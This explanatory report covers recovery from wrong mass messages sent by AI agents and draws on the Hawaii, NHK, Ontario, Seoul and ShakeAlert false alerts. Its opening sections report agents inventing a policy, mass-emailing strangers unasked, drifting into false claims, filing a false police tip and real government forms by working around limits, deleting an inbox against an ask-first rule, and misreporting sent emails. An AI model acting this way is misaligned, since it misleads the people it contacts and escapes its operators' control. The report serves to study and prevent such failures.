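# Recovering from erroneous mass communications issued by autonomous AI agents

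## How AI agents come to send wrong messages to many people

An erroneous mass communication is a message that reaches a large audience but should not have been sent, or should have been sent in a different form. Recovery means stopping the message, telling recipients it was wrong, and helping those who acted on it. Nobody can fully take back a message once people have read it. The problem is older than AI. In January 2018, a state employee in Hawaii sent a ballistic-missile warning to phones across the islands when no missile was coming. Since then, software has become able to write and send such messages on its own.

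An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions with software tools, such as sending email, without a person directing each step. A mass communication is one message, or many near-identical ones, sent to a large audience by text, email, app notification, public post, call or siren. An agent that writes a slightly different note to each of 150 strangers has therefore sent a mass communication, even if each email had only one recipient. *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, by emailexpert, explains that the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus similarly counts substantially similar content as spam when it is sent at scale to people who never agreed to it. A message's scope is the set of people it is addressed to. A false alert is a warning sent when there is no danger, or to people whom the danger does not concern.

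### The record so far

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding tool, kept getting logged out when they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that there was no new policy and that Sam was a bot. The story spread through Reddit and Hacker News, users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and co-founder Michael Truell denied on Reddit that the policy existed. A software bug that showed up on slow connections apparently caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes the company as saying that it now labels AI-written support email. Sam answered questions one at a time, so it was a chatbot and not a fully autonomous agent. The public reports do not give the number of customers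 who received the reply.

AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models from several companies work towards shared goals. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each agent has its own computer, memory files, email and a group chat. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators. The exact number is uncertain because an AI-written timeline on the same page counts 157 "acts" by Christmas Day. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, responded furiously in public. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote back "Stop."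 On 26 December the organisers banned unsolicited email.

In the third case, the message was addressed to a single police department. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a tip form. The model filled it in, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the department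 on 7 October. Nobody was misled, but the sender did not notice its wrong message for 81 days.

Few other cases are well documented, and no well-sourced case from 2026 of an autonomous agent wrongly messaging thousands of people appears to be public. *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported one user's unverified claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a linked Gmail account. A user's posts on Hacker News and Reddit exposed the Cursor reply, a famous recipient's anger drew attention to the Village emails, and Anthropic itself disclosed the Philadelphia tip. A company that texts its customers something wrong and quietly sends a correction has little reason to publicize the mistake. The public cases are therefore good evidence of how agents go wrong, but they don't show how often it happens.

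### Six steps, and the errors that enter at each

A wrong message that runs its full course goes through six steps. The agent forms a belief, writes the message, gets authority to send it, and sends it. People then read it, and act on it or pass it on. The Philadelphia tip was sent but got no further, because the site marked it as spam.

Most false content starts with a false statement that the agent treats as true when it picks its next action. The statement may come from a record the agent has read, from its own notes or from another agent. An agent that works for days cannot keep everything it has seen in view, so it relies on condensed notes, and qualifications get lost in the condensing. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how OpenAI's model o3 invented plausible placeholders when it could not find the data it needed, and later probably lost track of having invented them.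 Agents also mix up who did what. In *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of a day in the AI Village, an agent announces that it has already mentioned a reader's question in the chat, when a different agent had done so.

Agents can also introduce false claims as they write. Some weeks before the kindness campaign, four Claude models in the Village attempted to send about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, and most of the emails contained false claims. One batch promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International had politely declined it, but after some tens of emails the agents were describing the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally". The other batch promoted a puzzle game. Most of the agents started out accurate but, by Tekofsky's estimate, drifted from the facts after about five to ten emails. A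 reviewer who checked only the first few emails from these agents would have missed the later errors.

Agents seem least like people at the step of establishing authority to send. Two errors occur here, sending with **no authority** and a **test sent as live**. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions ruled out logins, purchases, personal data and anything destructive but did not mention forms, and the model submitted one. The Village agents had a goal and a working email account, and they emailed strangers without being told to. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of AI agents, reports that agents repeatedly misrepresented what humans had intended or authorised. Agents can also lose an explicit rule partway through a job, as when one called OpenClaw lost its user's instruction to ask before acting and began deleting her inbox.

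The clearest case of a test that affected a real system also comes from Anthropic. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of misbehaviour. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice environments failed to load. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune confirms only that forms went to an undisclosed government website, so the number and the department rest on Cross, the weaker source. This explanation is plausible whether or not those details are right, because most of the behaviour in Anthropic's report was what the company calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around the restriction instead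 of stopping.

An agent can also make mistakes in sending a message whose content is true. The most obvious is sending it to the **wrong audience**. In the autumn the Village agents invented most of the email addresses they wrote to, so only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached a person. By December they had become better at finding real addresses. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how the Pike email was sent, and found that the agent had obtained his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes.

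Those logs also show how **duplicates** could arise. The agent took just under six minutes from finding the address to sending the email, and its session ended several times in between. Each new session had only a written note to go by, which said that the address had been entered but the body had not, and that the email had not been sent. Because the agents often reported sending emails they had never sent, they checked every email against the count in the Sent folder, which went from 58 to 59. If a note had made the opposite mistake and listed a sent email as unsent, the next session would have sent the same thanks again. With a list of 200,000 names, everyone on it would have received the same text twice. This is an inference from the logs, as no public case shows an agent doing it.

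Messages sent at the **wrong time** are the least documented. Pike received his email at 5:43 in the morning, which was rude but not dangerous. A true warning is dangerous when it goes out after the danger has passed or before the people in charge have confirmed it.

Once people read a message, the sender can't control what happens to it. Readers judge it by what they can see, mainly the sender's name and the channel it came through. Some then act on it, and some pass it on. In the Cursor case, customers cancelled and also posted about the login policy. Many of the people who got angry about it on Reddit had presumably never written to support, so a correction emailed only to the customers who had would have missed them.

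### What an agent adds to ordinary carelessness

People make all six of these mistakes, and the employee in Hawaii made theirs without AI. It is fair to ask whether agents need separate treatment.

AI agents send wrong messages to many people partly because they work quickly. A text-messaging service delivers at the same rate whether a person or an agent starts the send, but an agent shortens the time before sending, when a clerk might reread the draft or a colleague might ask where a number came from. Having someone watch the agent does not restore that time. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) recounts how a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, in nine seconds while the founder, who was monitoring it, could do nothing.

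Copies of a model given the same record are likely to misread it in the same way, whereas human clerks usually make different mistakes, and one of them will object. The Heifer emails are the best evidence for this, because the agents there could have caught each other's errors. Claude Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the charity's rejection and a chat message in which another Claude model called the exchange "social proof". The emails were based on the false statement. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor checker in an approval step.

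A language model writes just as fluently when a fact is invented as when it is well supported, so its messages lack the signs of doubt that readers can pick up in a nervous employee's email. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) quotes a description of these systems as "plausibility engines" and reports a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff tried to expose errors in AI output. The harder they pushed, the more the model used persuasion, including flattery. A supervisor who asks an agent "are you sure?" may therefore get a more persuasive argument for the same mistake.

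Last, recipients may not know that software wrote the message. Even much cruder programs have fooled people. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* recalls that decades ago, readers of the online discussion network Usenet thought a real person was writing the posts of "Mark V. Shaney", a simple text generator that Rob Pike helped to build. Cursor's customers believed Sam, the company's AI support agent, partly because it had a name. Labelling helps, but it does not make an unwanted message welcome. The email to Pike was signed with a model's name and carried a notice that the sender was an AI system, and he was enraged precisely because an AI had sent it.

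One advantage agents have over human staff is that an operator can put a limit in the software around an agent and it will hold for every copy at once, which training cannot achieve with staff.

### What a wrong message costs

A rough formula helps in deciding which limits are worth having:

harm = N × b × a × c

N is the number of people the message reaches, b is the share of them who believe it, a is the share of believers who act on it, and c is the average cost of acting. The harm is the product of these four factors, so halving any one of them halves the harm. Each later stage of the work affects a different factor.

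| Factor | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| N, people reached | A rate limit (a cap, enforced outside the agent, on how many people or messages it can reach in a given time); staged sending (a small first group, a wait for signs of error, then the rest); a hold (a fixed delay during which someone can withdraw the message); a cancellation (an instruction to the channel to stop delivering) |
| b, share who believe | A correction, meaning a new message that tells recipients the earlier one was wrong |
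| a, share who act | A short time to correct, counted in minutes from the first wrong message to the first correction through the same channel; clear advice on what to do now |
| c, cost of acting | Help with undoing the action; refunds and other amends |

Before any of this, an approval gate in the software can make a wrong message less likely to go out by holding each message until a named person or a separate check releases it. Cancelling a message does not reduce b, because recipients learn nothing from the cancellation. Even after a good correction, b rarely falls to zero, because a false statement continues to shape people's reasoning after they have read and accepted the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

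The formula omits the harm of being contacted at all, which the Village emails caused whether or not recipients believed them. It also omits some people's loss of trust in later warnings and the delay that caution causes, since a hold that delays false alerts by ten minutes delays true ones by just as long.

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate these factors. A water utility runs an agent that reads laboratory results and texts customers about repairs and water quality. At 14:00 the agent opens a record that lists a contaminant in micrograms per litre and misreads the unit as milligrams, which makes the figure a thousand times too high. The water is safe, but the agent writes a short, calm, well-phrased text telling people not to drink it. Its account has permission to send the text because it sends repair notices every week, and the software does not distinguish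 those notices from safety warnings. The texts go to 200,000 households at 20,000 a minute, so the last one leaves at 14:10.

Suppose that 80% of households believe the text, half of those buy bottled water, and each buyer spends $10. Then 80,000 households spend a total of $800,000 on water they did not need. If someone stops the sending at 14:03, the text has reached 60,000 households and the total drops to $240,000. If a correction then reaches those households soon enough to halve the number who buy water, it drops to $120,000. If nobody notices until 14:12, all 200,000 households have been sent the text, and the utility can only correct it and make amends.

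## The 2018 Hawaii false missile alert and how other false alerts were corrected

On Saturday 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state of a ballistic missile that did not exist. It sent the warning through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), which send short warnings to all mobile phones in an area, and at the same time through the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts television and radio. *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis's (2018) testimony to a US Senate committee, reports that phone carriers and most broadcasters relayed the warning within seconds. In the water utility example, a quick operator could stop most of the texts because sending them takes ten minutes, but the Hawaii agency had no time to do this. N in the harm formula reached its maximum almost immediately, and only a correction could reduce the harm that followed.

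McGinnis was a deputy bureau chief at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of phone and broadcast networks. The FCC sent two investigators to Hawaii and published its final report that April, so the case is unusually well documented. Because a person sent the alert, the case is weak evidence about how AI agents go wrong. It is more useful for studying how an organisation comes to issue a correction after misleading a large audience, since people will probably do that work even when an agent sent the message.

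### From 8:07 to 8:45

The false alert began with an unannounced drill. At 8:05 the midnight shift supervisor posed as US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch, in a phone call to the day shift's three warning officers. According to the timeline Wiley (2018) gave the FCC's commissioners in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, at 8:07 one officer opened a menu that mixed test and live templates, chose the live missile alert, and clicked "yes" when asked to confirm. People across the islands read on their phones that a missile was inbound, that they should seek immediate shelter, and that this was not a drill.

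Staff in the watch centre learned that a real alert had gone to the public when the officer's phone sounded at 8:08. At 8:09 the agency's director told Governor David Ige that the alert was false, and at 8:10 the director and Pacific Command agreed that there had been no launch. Staff cancelled the alert at 8:12, but this could only keep it from reaching phones that had been off or out of range. People who had received the warning still had it on their screens and had not been told it was wrong.

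From 8:13 to 8:26 staff called county emergency managers and radio and television stations, while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines. Tulsi Gabbard, who represented part of Hawaii in Congress, tweeted at 8:19 that there was no threat, and the agency posted the same message on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. Ige repeated the agency's notice at 8:24, and said he could not do so sooner because he did not know his Twitter password.

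Staff did not meet until 8:27 to discuss sending a second message through the systems that had carried the first. At 8:30 they called the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs IPAWS, the federal gateway authorities use to send alerts to phones, television and radio. They got through on the second attempt, and within 45 seconds everyone on the call agreed that a correction could go out under the code for a "Civil Emergency Message". At 8:31 a deputy branch chief logged in and began to create the correction, which reached phones at 8:45.

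The correction went out 38 minutes after the false alert. Noticing the error took one minute. Another 19 passed before anyone met to discuss correcting it through the alert systems. Settling the message code took four more, and creating and sending the correction took the last 14.

### Why the alert went out

The supervisor's call was a recording that opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the agency's script required. The middle mistakenly used text from a live alert, including the words "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert later wrote that they had heard those words but not "exercise". The other officers on duty heard "exercise" and understood that the call was a drill.

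McGinnis testified that the midnight supervisor had mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand, and only orally. The day supervisor thought it was for the officers going home and was not in the watch centre when the call came, which left the officers there unsupervised. Hawaii also ran an unusual number of drills without notice. Other emergency agencies told the FCC that they normally schedule theirs.

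The agency's rules allowed a single officer to send a missile alert to the entire state. Wiley described its software as having one interface and one login for both tests and live alerts, with a confirmation prompt that was worded the same for both and did not show the text about to be sent. Most of the industry puts live alerting behind a separate login or in a separate application.

Early accounts said an employee had picked the wrong item from a menu by mistake. The employee claimed to have believed the missile was real. When Wiley spoke in January, the employee had refused to meet the investigators, and Wiley would not say whether the claim was credible. The final report accepted the claim, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018) quotes its finding that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real".

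A confirmation prompt that reads "this is LIVE and will reach every phone in the state" would stop someone who had clicked the wrong line. It would not have stopped this officer, who meant to send a live alert and would have confirmed it however the prompt was worded. An agent that has misread micrograms as milligrams will likewise confirm its warning, because it intends to send it.

McGinnis argued that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, since only the sender had misunderstood the call. This claim is fairly solid. Colleagues in the same room had heard the same recording and knew it was an exercise, but the software did not require their approval. A second officer who had also missed the word "exercise" would have signed, however, so the safeguard depends on the two officers not making the same mistake.

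### Why the correction took 38 minutes

None of these causes explains the delay, because the agency knew by 8:10 that there was no missile and still had access to the same alerting software.

Hawaii's emergency management agency was slow to correct the alert mainly because it had never considered that it might send a false one. Its drill checklist had no step for sending the public an "all clear" or, as Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) note in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, for telling the agency's public information officer, whose job was to speak to the media. With no procedure or prepared text, staff telephoned people, posted on social media and wrote the correction from scratch. The agency added a "false alarm" option to its alerting menu within days and has since written correction templates, so the fixes were neither expensive nor technically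 hard.

Observers most often attribute the delay to doubt about authority. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) attributes it to local officials who believed they needed federal approval, and Ige said something similar on the day. The timeline supports this only in part. The call to FEMA took under a minute once someone answered, and choosing a code and reaching FEMA took four of the 38 minutes. The belief may have delayed the correction further if it discouraged staff from trying the alert systems before 8:27, but the published timeline does not show whether it did.

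The role of the phone network is also in dispute. A state review found that important officials could not reach each other because wireless networks were saturated. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) quotes at length from the FCC's report, whose investigators found no evidence that congestion kept staff at Hawaii's emergency management agency from reaching state and local authorities or FEMA. The staff had access to two federal services that give emergency workers priority on crowded networks, but none reported using either. Separately, a surge of calls from the public to the agency overwhelmed its few staff.

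The Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* gives the investigators' overall conclusion that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. The claim about the delay is easier to accept, because staff could have completed all the slow steps between 8:12 and 8:45 before that day, by settling who would decide on a correction, which code to use and what the message would say. The FCC recommended that agencies write such procedures in advance and issue corrections over the same systems that carried the false alert.

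### What the alert did to people

Richard Ling and Brett Oppegaard studied 418 people's accounts of the 2018 Hawaii alert and found that 28% believed it at first, 45% were unsure and 27% did not believe it. Some people doubted it because they heard no sirens. Just over a quarter of respondents checked no other source.

The findings of two other studies seem to conflict on what people did. In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most did not take shelter immediately but looked for confirmation first, which disaster researchers call "milling". Gissing and Avci, in a conference paper, coded 207 media interviews. They counted 136 people who took some protective action and estimated that 64 may not have tried to verify the warning.

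Much of the gap comes from differences in definitions and sampling. Gissing and Avci's protective actions include calling or texting other people, which DeYoung's team would probably have counted as milling. Only 43 of the 207 said they tried to shelter in the building they were in, and 15 tried to leave a building to find shelter elsewhere. Reporters also chose whom to interview and what to quote, and someone who hid in a bathroom makes a better story than someone who checked a news site. DeYoung's sample is biased in the other direction, since people recruited online are more likely to check things online. The same bias affects the University of Georgia's press release about the survey, *Don’t panic*, which reports that 16% of respondents saw and shared Gabbard's tweet. The share across the whole state was probably lower.

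Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver, psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, came closest to measuring distress over time. They analyzed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who were probably residents of Hawaii, posted from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it (UC Irvine, 2019), and calculated the share containing anxiety words such as "afraid" or "worried". *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* (Warren, 2019) gives the daily share as about 3% in the weeks before the alert and about 8% on the day.

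Distress fell after the correction, but slowly. Anxious language grew by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the phone correction at 8:45, then declined, taking about two days to settle. People who had used no anxiety words in the weeks before the alert took the longest, 41 hours, and even then they used more of them than before. Those who had used a moderate number settled in 23 hours. A small group who had been the most anxious beforehand used fewer anxiety words afterwards, which the researchers had not expected.

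Language on Twitter kept becoming more anxious after the agency and Gabbard tweeted corrections at about 8:20, although users retweeted them 35,000 times. Silver said that some people did not know whether to believe the tweets. A missile from North Korea would have landed within about 15 minutes, yet the language was still becoming more anxious at 8:25, after the danger would have passed. The 8:45 message is therefore the most likely reason that the anxiety began to fall, but this is an inference, because no comparable population went without a correction and fear fades anyway. Tweets are also a rough gauge of feeling, and the people who write them are not typical of the public.

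The correction also brought new complaints. Murthy and colleagues, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), searched Twitter for posts about the alert and, after removing retweets and quote tweets, kept 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. In the earlier tweets, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and described their fear. In the later ones, people were still afraid, but they also blamed the agency, complained about the delay and about not having known how to take shelter, and asked how they could believe the next alert. The researchers did not count how often each theme occurred, and their search was not limited to people in Hawaii, so the study cannot show how many of the people who received the alert felt this way.

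Some harms do not appear in these figures. One man, believing he was about to die, said goodbye to his children and then had a heart attack, which he survived.

### Japan, Ontario and Seoul

On 16 January 2018, three days after the Hawaii alert, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK made almost the same mistake. A member of its news staff alerted the 300,000 users of its news and disaster app that North Korea appeared to have launched a missile. Within five minutes, NHK posted a notice on its website that the alert was false, and the public reaction was much milder than in Hawaii. NHK routinely sent an alert for each North Korean missile test, so its staff had a familiar procedure for sending one, much as the utility's agent does for its weekly repair notices.

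Ontario's false alert two years later had a similar cause to Hawaii's but took much longer to correct. At 7:23 on Sunday 12 January 2020, phones, televisions and radios across the Canadian province carried an alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station, near Toronto. A provincial duty officer running a routine internal test at the start of a shift had used the live system instead of the training one. The station's operator, Ontario Power Generation, said on Twitter roughly 40 minutes later that the alert was a mistake. The province sent its correction to phones at 9:11, 108 minutes after the error. Its own review blamed the delay on gaps in procedure and training. The FCC had found similar problems in Hawaii, and its recommendations had been public for 21 months when Ontario sent the false alert.

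The Ontario alert was much less frightening, however. It reported no abnormal release of radioactivity and told people near the station that they did not need to take protective action. In the harm formula, a (the share of believers who act) was low from the start, and a long delay in correcting it did less damage than it would have after a missile alert.

Seoul issued a mistaken alert on 31 May 2023 in response to a real danger elsewhere. Early that morning, North Korea launched a rocket carrying a satellite over the sea west of the peninsula. South Korea's interior ministry notified local governments of an alert on islands near the rocket's path and told areas that had not received it to issue their own. The ministry meant parts of those islands, but Seoul officials thought the instruction applied to their city. At 6:41 a.m. the city texted its more than nine million residents to prepare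 to evacuate and to let children and the elderly go first, without giving a reason or a destination. At 7:03 the ministry texted that the city had issued the alert in error, and at 7:25 the city texted that the alert was over.

Seoul's mayor, Oh Se-hoon, apologised for the confusion but maintained that the alert was an overreaction, not a mistake. Residents had a warning without an explanation for 22 minutes, and afterwards two authorities disagreed about whether it had been wrong. Residents of Los Angeles County were in the same position in January 2025, when a wildfire evacuation alert reached far too many of them.

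| Case | Audience | Cause | Time to correct | Channel of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHK, January 2018 | 300,000 app users | Staff error in sending an app alert | Within 5 minutes, on a different channel | Website |
| Seoul, May 2023 | More than 9 million residents | City misread a ministry notice | 22 minutes | Text to phones, from the ministry and not the city |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Phones, television and radio across the state | Officer took a drill for a real attack | 38 minutes (13 to the first official denial, on social media) | Phones, television and radio |
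| Ontario, January 2020 | Phones, television and radio across the province | Officer ran a test in the live system | 108 minutes | Phones |

### How much four cases reveal about speed

The times in the table run from five minutes to 108, but they do not all measure the same thing. NHK posted its notice on a website that people had to visit, so its five minutes is more comparable to Hawaii's 13 minutes than to Hawaii's 38. In Seoul, the first correction came from a different sender than the alert. The four cases are also weak evidence of how quickly organisations usually correct themselves, because journalists and regulators write about the errors that frightened people or lasted a long time. A false alert corrected in two minutes rarely gets a review, and one that is never corrected may not get one either.

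These cases also don't show how much harm each extra minute does. The slowest correction followed the mildest message. NHK's audience was a small fraction of the size of the others, it is a broadcaster and not a government, and the Japanese public had grown used to missile alerts, so nobody can tell how much of the calm in Japan came from the quick correction. The Hawaii tweets are the closest thing to evidence of this, and they come from a single event.

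The cases are more useful for showing where the time goes. In Hawaii, the networks delivered the original alert in seconds and could have delivered a correction just as fast. Of the 38 minutes the agency took to send one, 33 passed before it began discussing a correction through those networks or while it was creating one. If an agency has already written the text and decided who can send it, a correction in close to NHK's five minutes looks achievable. This is an inference from the timeline, not a measured result, but Ontario's review also supports it, and it does not depend on whether a person or an agent made the original mistake.

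How much a faster correction helps depends on how quickly recipients act. In Hawaii, people called their families and ran for shelter at once. A correction at 8:12 would have come too late to prevent much of that, but it would have spared them half an hour of waiting. People respond more slowly to a warning about tap water. If the utility took as long as Hawaii did, its correction would start going out at 14:38 and reach the last household at 14:48, when many customers would already be back from the shop. If it took five minutes, most would not yet have left home.

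## Deciding which messages an agent may send without a person

Even a correction sent after five minutes comes too late for people who act at once, so it is better to stop a wrong message before it goes out. If a person reviewed every message, the agent would save little work, and a real warning would wait in the same queue as the repair notices. An operator therefore needs a rule for which messages the agent can send without review.

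Most published rules depend on whether someone can undo the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person confirm every irreversible action, such as sending email. The agent in *Magentic-UI* (2025) has a language model check each planned step, under instructions that a person must approve any email. Such a rule treats a reply to one customer the same as a text to 200,000 households, and it doesn't account for the harm that a delay can cause. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility, partly to avoid "approval fatigue", in which people approve requests by reflex because they get too many.

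For messages, four questions cover what these rules miss:

1. How many people will it reach?
2. What will they do when they read it?
3. Can they undo what they did?
4. What does each minute of waiting cost?

This scheme rests on reasoning, and no field trial of it appears to be public.

**Audience.** The recipient count should include everyone who gets a near-identical message, even if the copies go out one at a time, as Sam's replies did at Cursor. Software should take the count from the address list, because the audience hardly affects an agent's own decision to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of short scenarios that differed in one feature, and recorded how often each model acted without asking. Making the action irreversible lowered that rate by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, while making the result visible to other people barely changed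 it. Each feature had only 12 pairs, built from three situations, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

The operator should judge a message by what a reader who fully believes it would do in the next hour. A thank-you email requires no action. A notice of water repairs may lead someone to fill a kettle the night before, a do-not-drink text makes people go to the shop, and a tsunami siren makes them drive uphill in the dark.

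Whether an error can be undone depends on what readers did because of the message. The water utility can refund $10 spent on bottled water, but it can't undo a car crash or a skipped dose of medicine.

Whether a message can wait for a person to check it depends on the message rather than the system that sends it. The phone app MyShake carries earthquake warnings, which are useless if they arrive a minute late. Lin, in *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada*, recalls that in 2023 the app also sent a drill at 3:19 in the morning instead of 10:19, because someone had scheduled it in Greenwich time. The drill could have waited a day for a colleague to check it.

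### When a review is worth the wait

The answers on audience, action and undoing give an estimate of C, the cost of a wrong message. The answer on waiting gives L, the cost per minute of delaying a true one. Three more quantities are needed: p, the chance that the message is wrong; t, the minutes a review takes; and c, the share of wrong messages that the reviewer catches. (In the harm formula, c stood for the cost of acting.)

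Without a review, the expected cost of sending is p·C. With one, a fraction 1−c of the wrong messages still gets through, which costs p·(1−c)·C, and every true message arrives t minutes late, which costs (1−p)·L·t. Review therefore pays when

c·p·C > (1−p)·L·t

In an invented example, 2% of an agent's messages are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of those, each wrong message sent costs $1,000,000, and review takes 10 minutes. Review then saves an expected $14,000 per message. Delay is counted only for the 98% of messages that are correct, so its expected cost is that of 9.8 minutes. Review therefore pays as long as a minute's delay costs less than about $1,430.

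C is close to the $800,000 that the utility's customers would spend on bottled water after the false text. To estimate L, suppose the water really is contaminated and people in the 200,000 households drink 2,000 glasses of it a minute. If one glass in 1,000 makes someone ill, at a cost of $500, each minute of delay costs $1,000 and review is still worthwhile. If one glass in 100 makes someone ill, each minute costs $10,000, and a ten-minute review loses $98,000 but saves only $14,000. A one-minute review would still be worthwhile in that case, because it breaks even when a minute of delay costs about $14,300.

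The minutes in t include the time before the reviewer sees the request. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who has a fixed chance of answering in each period, so a one-in-twenty chance per minute would mean an average wait of 20 minutes. In that model, the agent can keep searching for the answer while its question is pending. The utility's agent could likewise fetch yesterday's samples while it waits.

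The inequality leaves out the reviewer's pay, which is trivial beside $14,000 but can determine whether small messages are worth reviewing. If a wrong reply to one customer costs $50, review saves 70 cents a reply before the reviewer's pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the expected harm of an unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it. If errors don't cause further errors, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. If they do, as the false claim about Heifer did in the AI Village, harm per action grows with the share of actions left unreviewed, and checking a sample can be cheapest. In the paper's example, expected harm is a third of the review cost, and a person should check about a fifth of the actions.

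### How little anyone knows about p

Between October 2019 and September 2023, 95 events reached the level for a public alert in ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, and 94 of them were real earthquakes (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*). The error rate is higher if a badly exaggerated warning counts as wrong. Lin notes that in 2021, phones across Northern California warned of a magnitude 6 earthquake when the real one was 4.7.

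No comparable record exists for AI agents that send warnings. Pochampally summarises the nearest figures, which come from a benchmark called AuthorizationBench, where agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Its tasks are based on real cases of overreach, so agents should exceed their authority less often in ordinary work, and exceeding authority is a different fault from stating something false. But most of the emails that the Village agents wrote to charities and journalists contained false claims.

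The break-even moves a long way over this range. With the other invented figures unchanged:

| Chance the message is wrong (p) | Break-even L, per minute | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 95 | $740 | ShakeAlert, 2019–2023 |
| 2% | $1,430 | Invented |
| 10.5% to 26.6% | $8,200 to $25,400 | Agents exceeding their authority in a benchmark |
| 83% | $350,000 | A rare warning from a very accurate agent (invented) |

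The last row applies to the utility. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 laboratory results a year and badly misreads one, while real contamination occurs once every five years. Over five years it would send five false warnings and one true one, so p is five in six even though the agent is right 99.99% of the time. With p that high, a ten-minute review of a do-not-drink text is worthwhile even if each minute of delay costs $10,000. An operator who estimates p from the agent's general accuracy will get the answer wrong for the messages that matter most.

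Uncertainty about p also favours review. An operator who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2% or 20% might settle on 2% as a compromise, but the right figure is the average, 10.1%, because both sides of the inequality are linear in p. That raises the break-even from $1,430 to about $7,860. A good record can lower the estimate of p, but it takes about 150 messages of the same kind without an error to be 95% confident that p is below 2%. An agent that sends repair notices every week could reach that in a few years, but it will never send enough contamination warnings to do so.

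### An earthquake that never happened

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake warning system, sends alerts without human approval. Seismometers detect an earthquake's first waves, software estimates its size and location, and phones receive an alert before the strong shaking arrives. According to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), staff are on duty around the clock, but they check an alert after it has gone out.

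People have no time to review earthquake alerts before they go out. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) examined a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, when about five million alerts reached phones. The software took 15 seconds to produce its first estimate, and the most warning people could have had before potentially damaging shaking was 5 to 55 seconds. One minute of human review would have delayed the alerts until after that shaking began.

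Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, go further and argue that a good system should deliberately accept many false alerts. They simulated an ideal system for someone whose losses from strong shaking would be 100 times the cost of taking cover. Alerting only when damaging shaking is more likely than not cuts that person's costs by 28%. Alerting at a 5% chance cuts them by 80%, although 79% of the alerts are then false. Their calculation omits equipment faults and any loss of trust after repeated false alerts, and the case for alerting early weakens as the protective action becomes more costly.

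At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People as far away as San Francisco received phone warnings telling them to take cover (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*).

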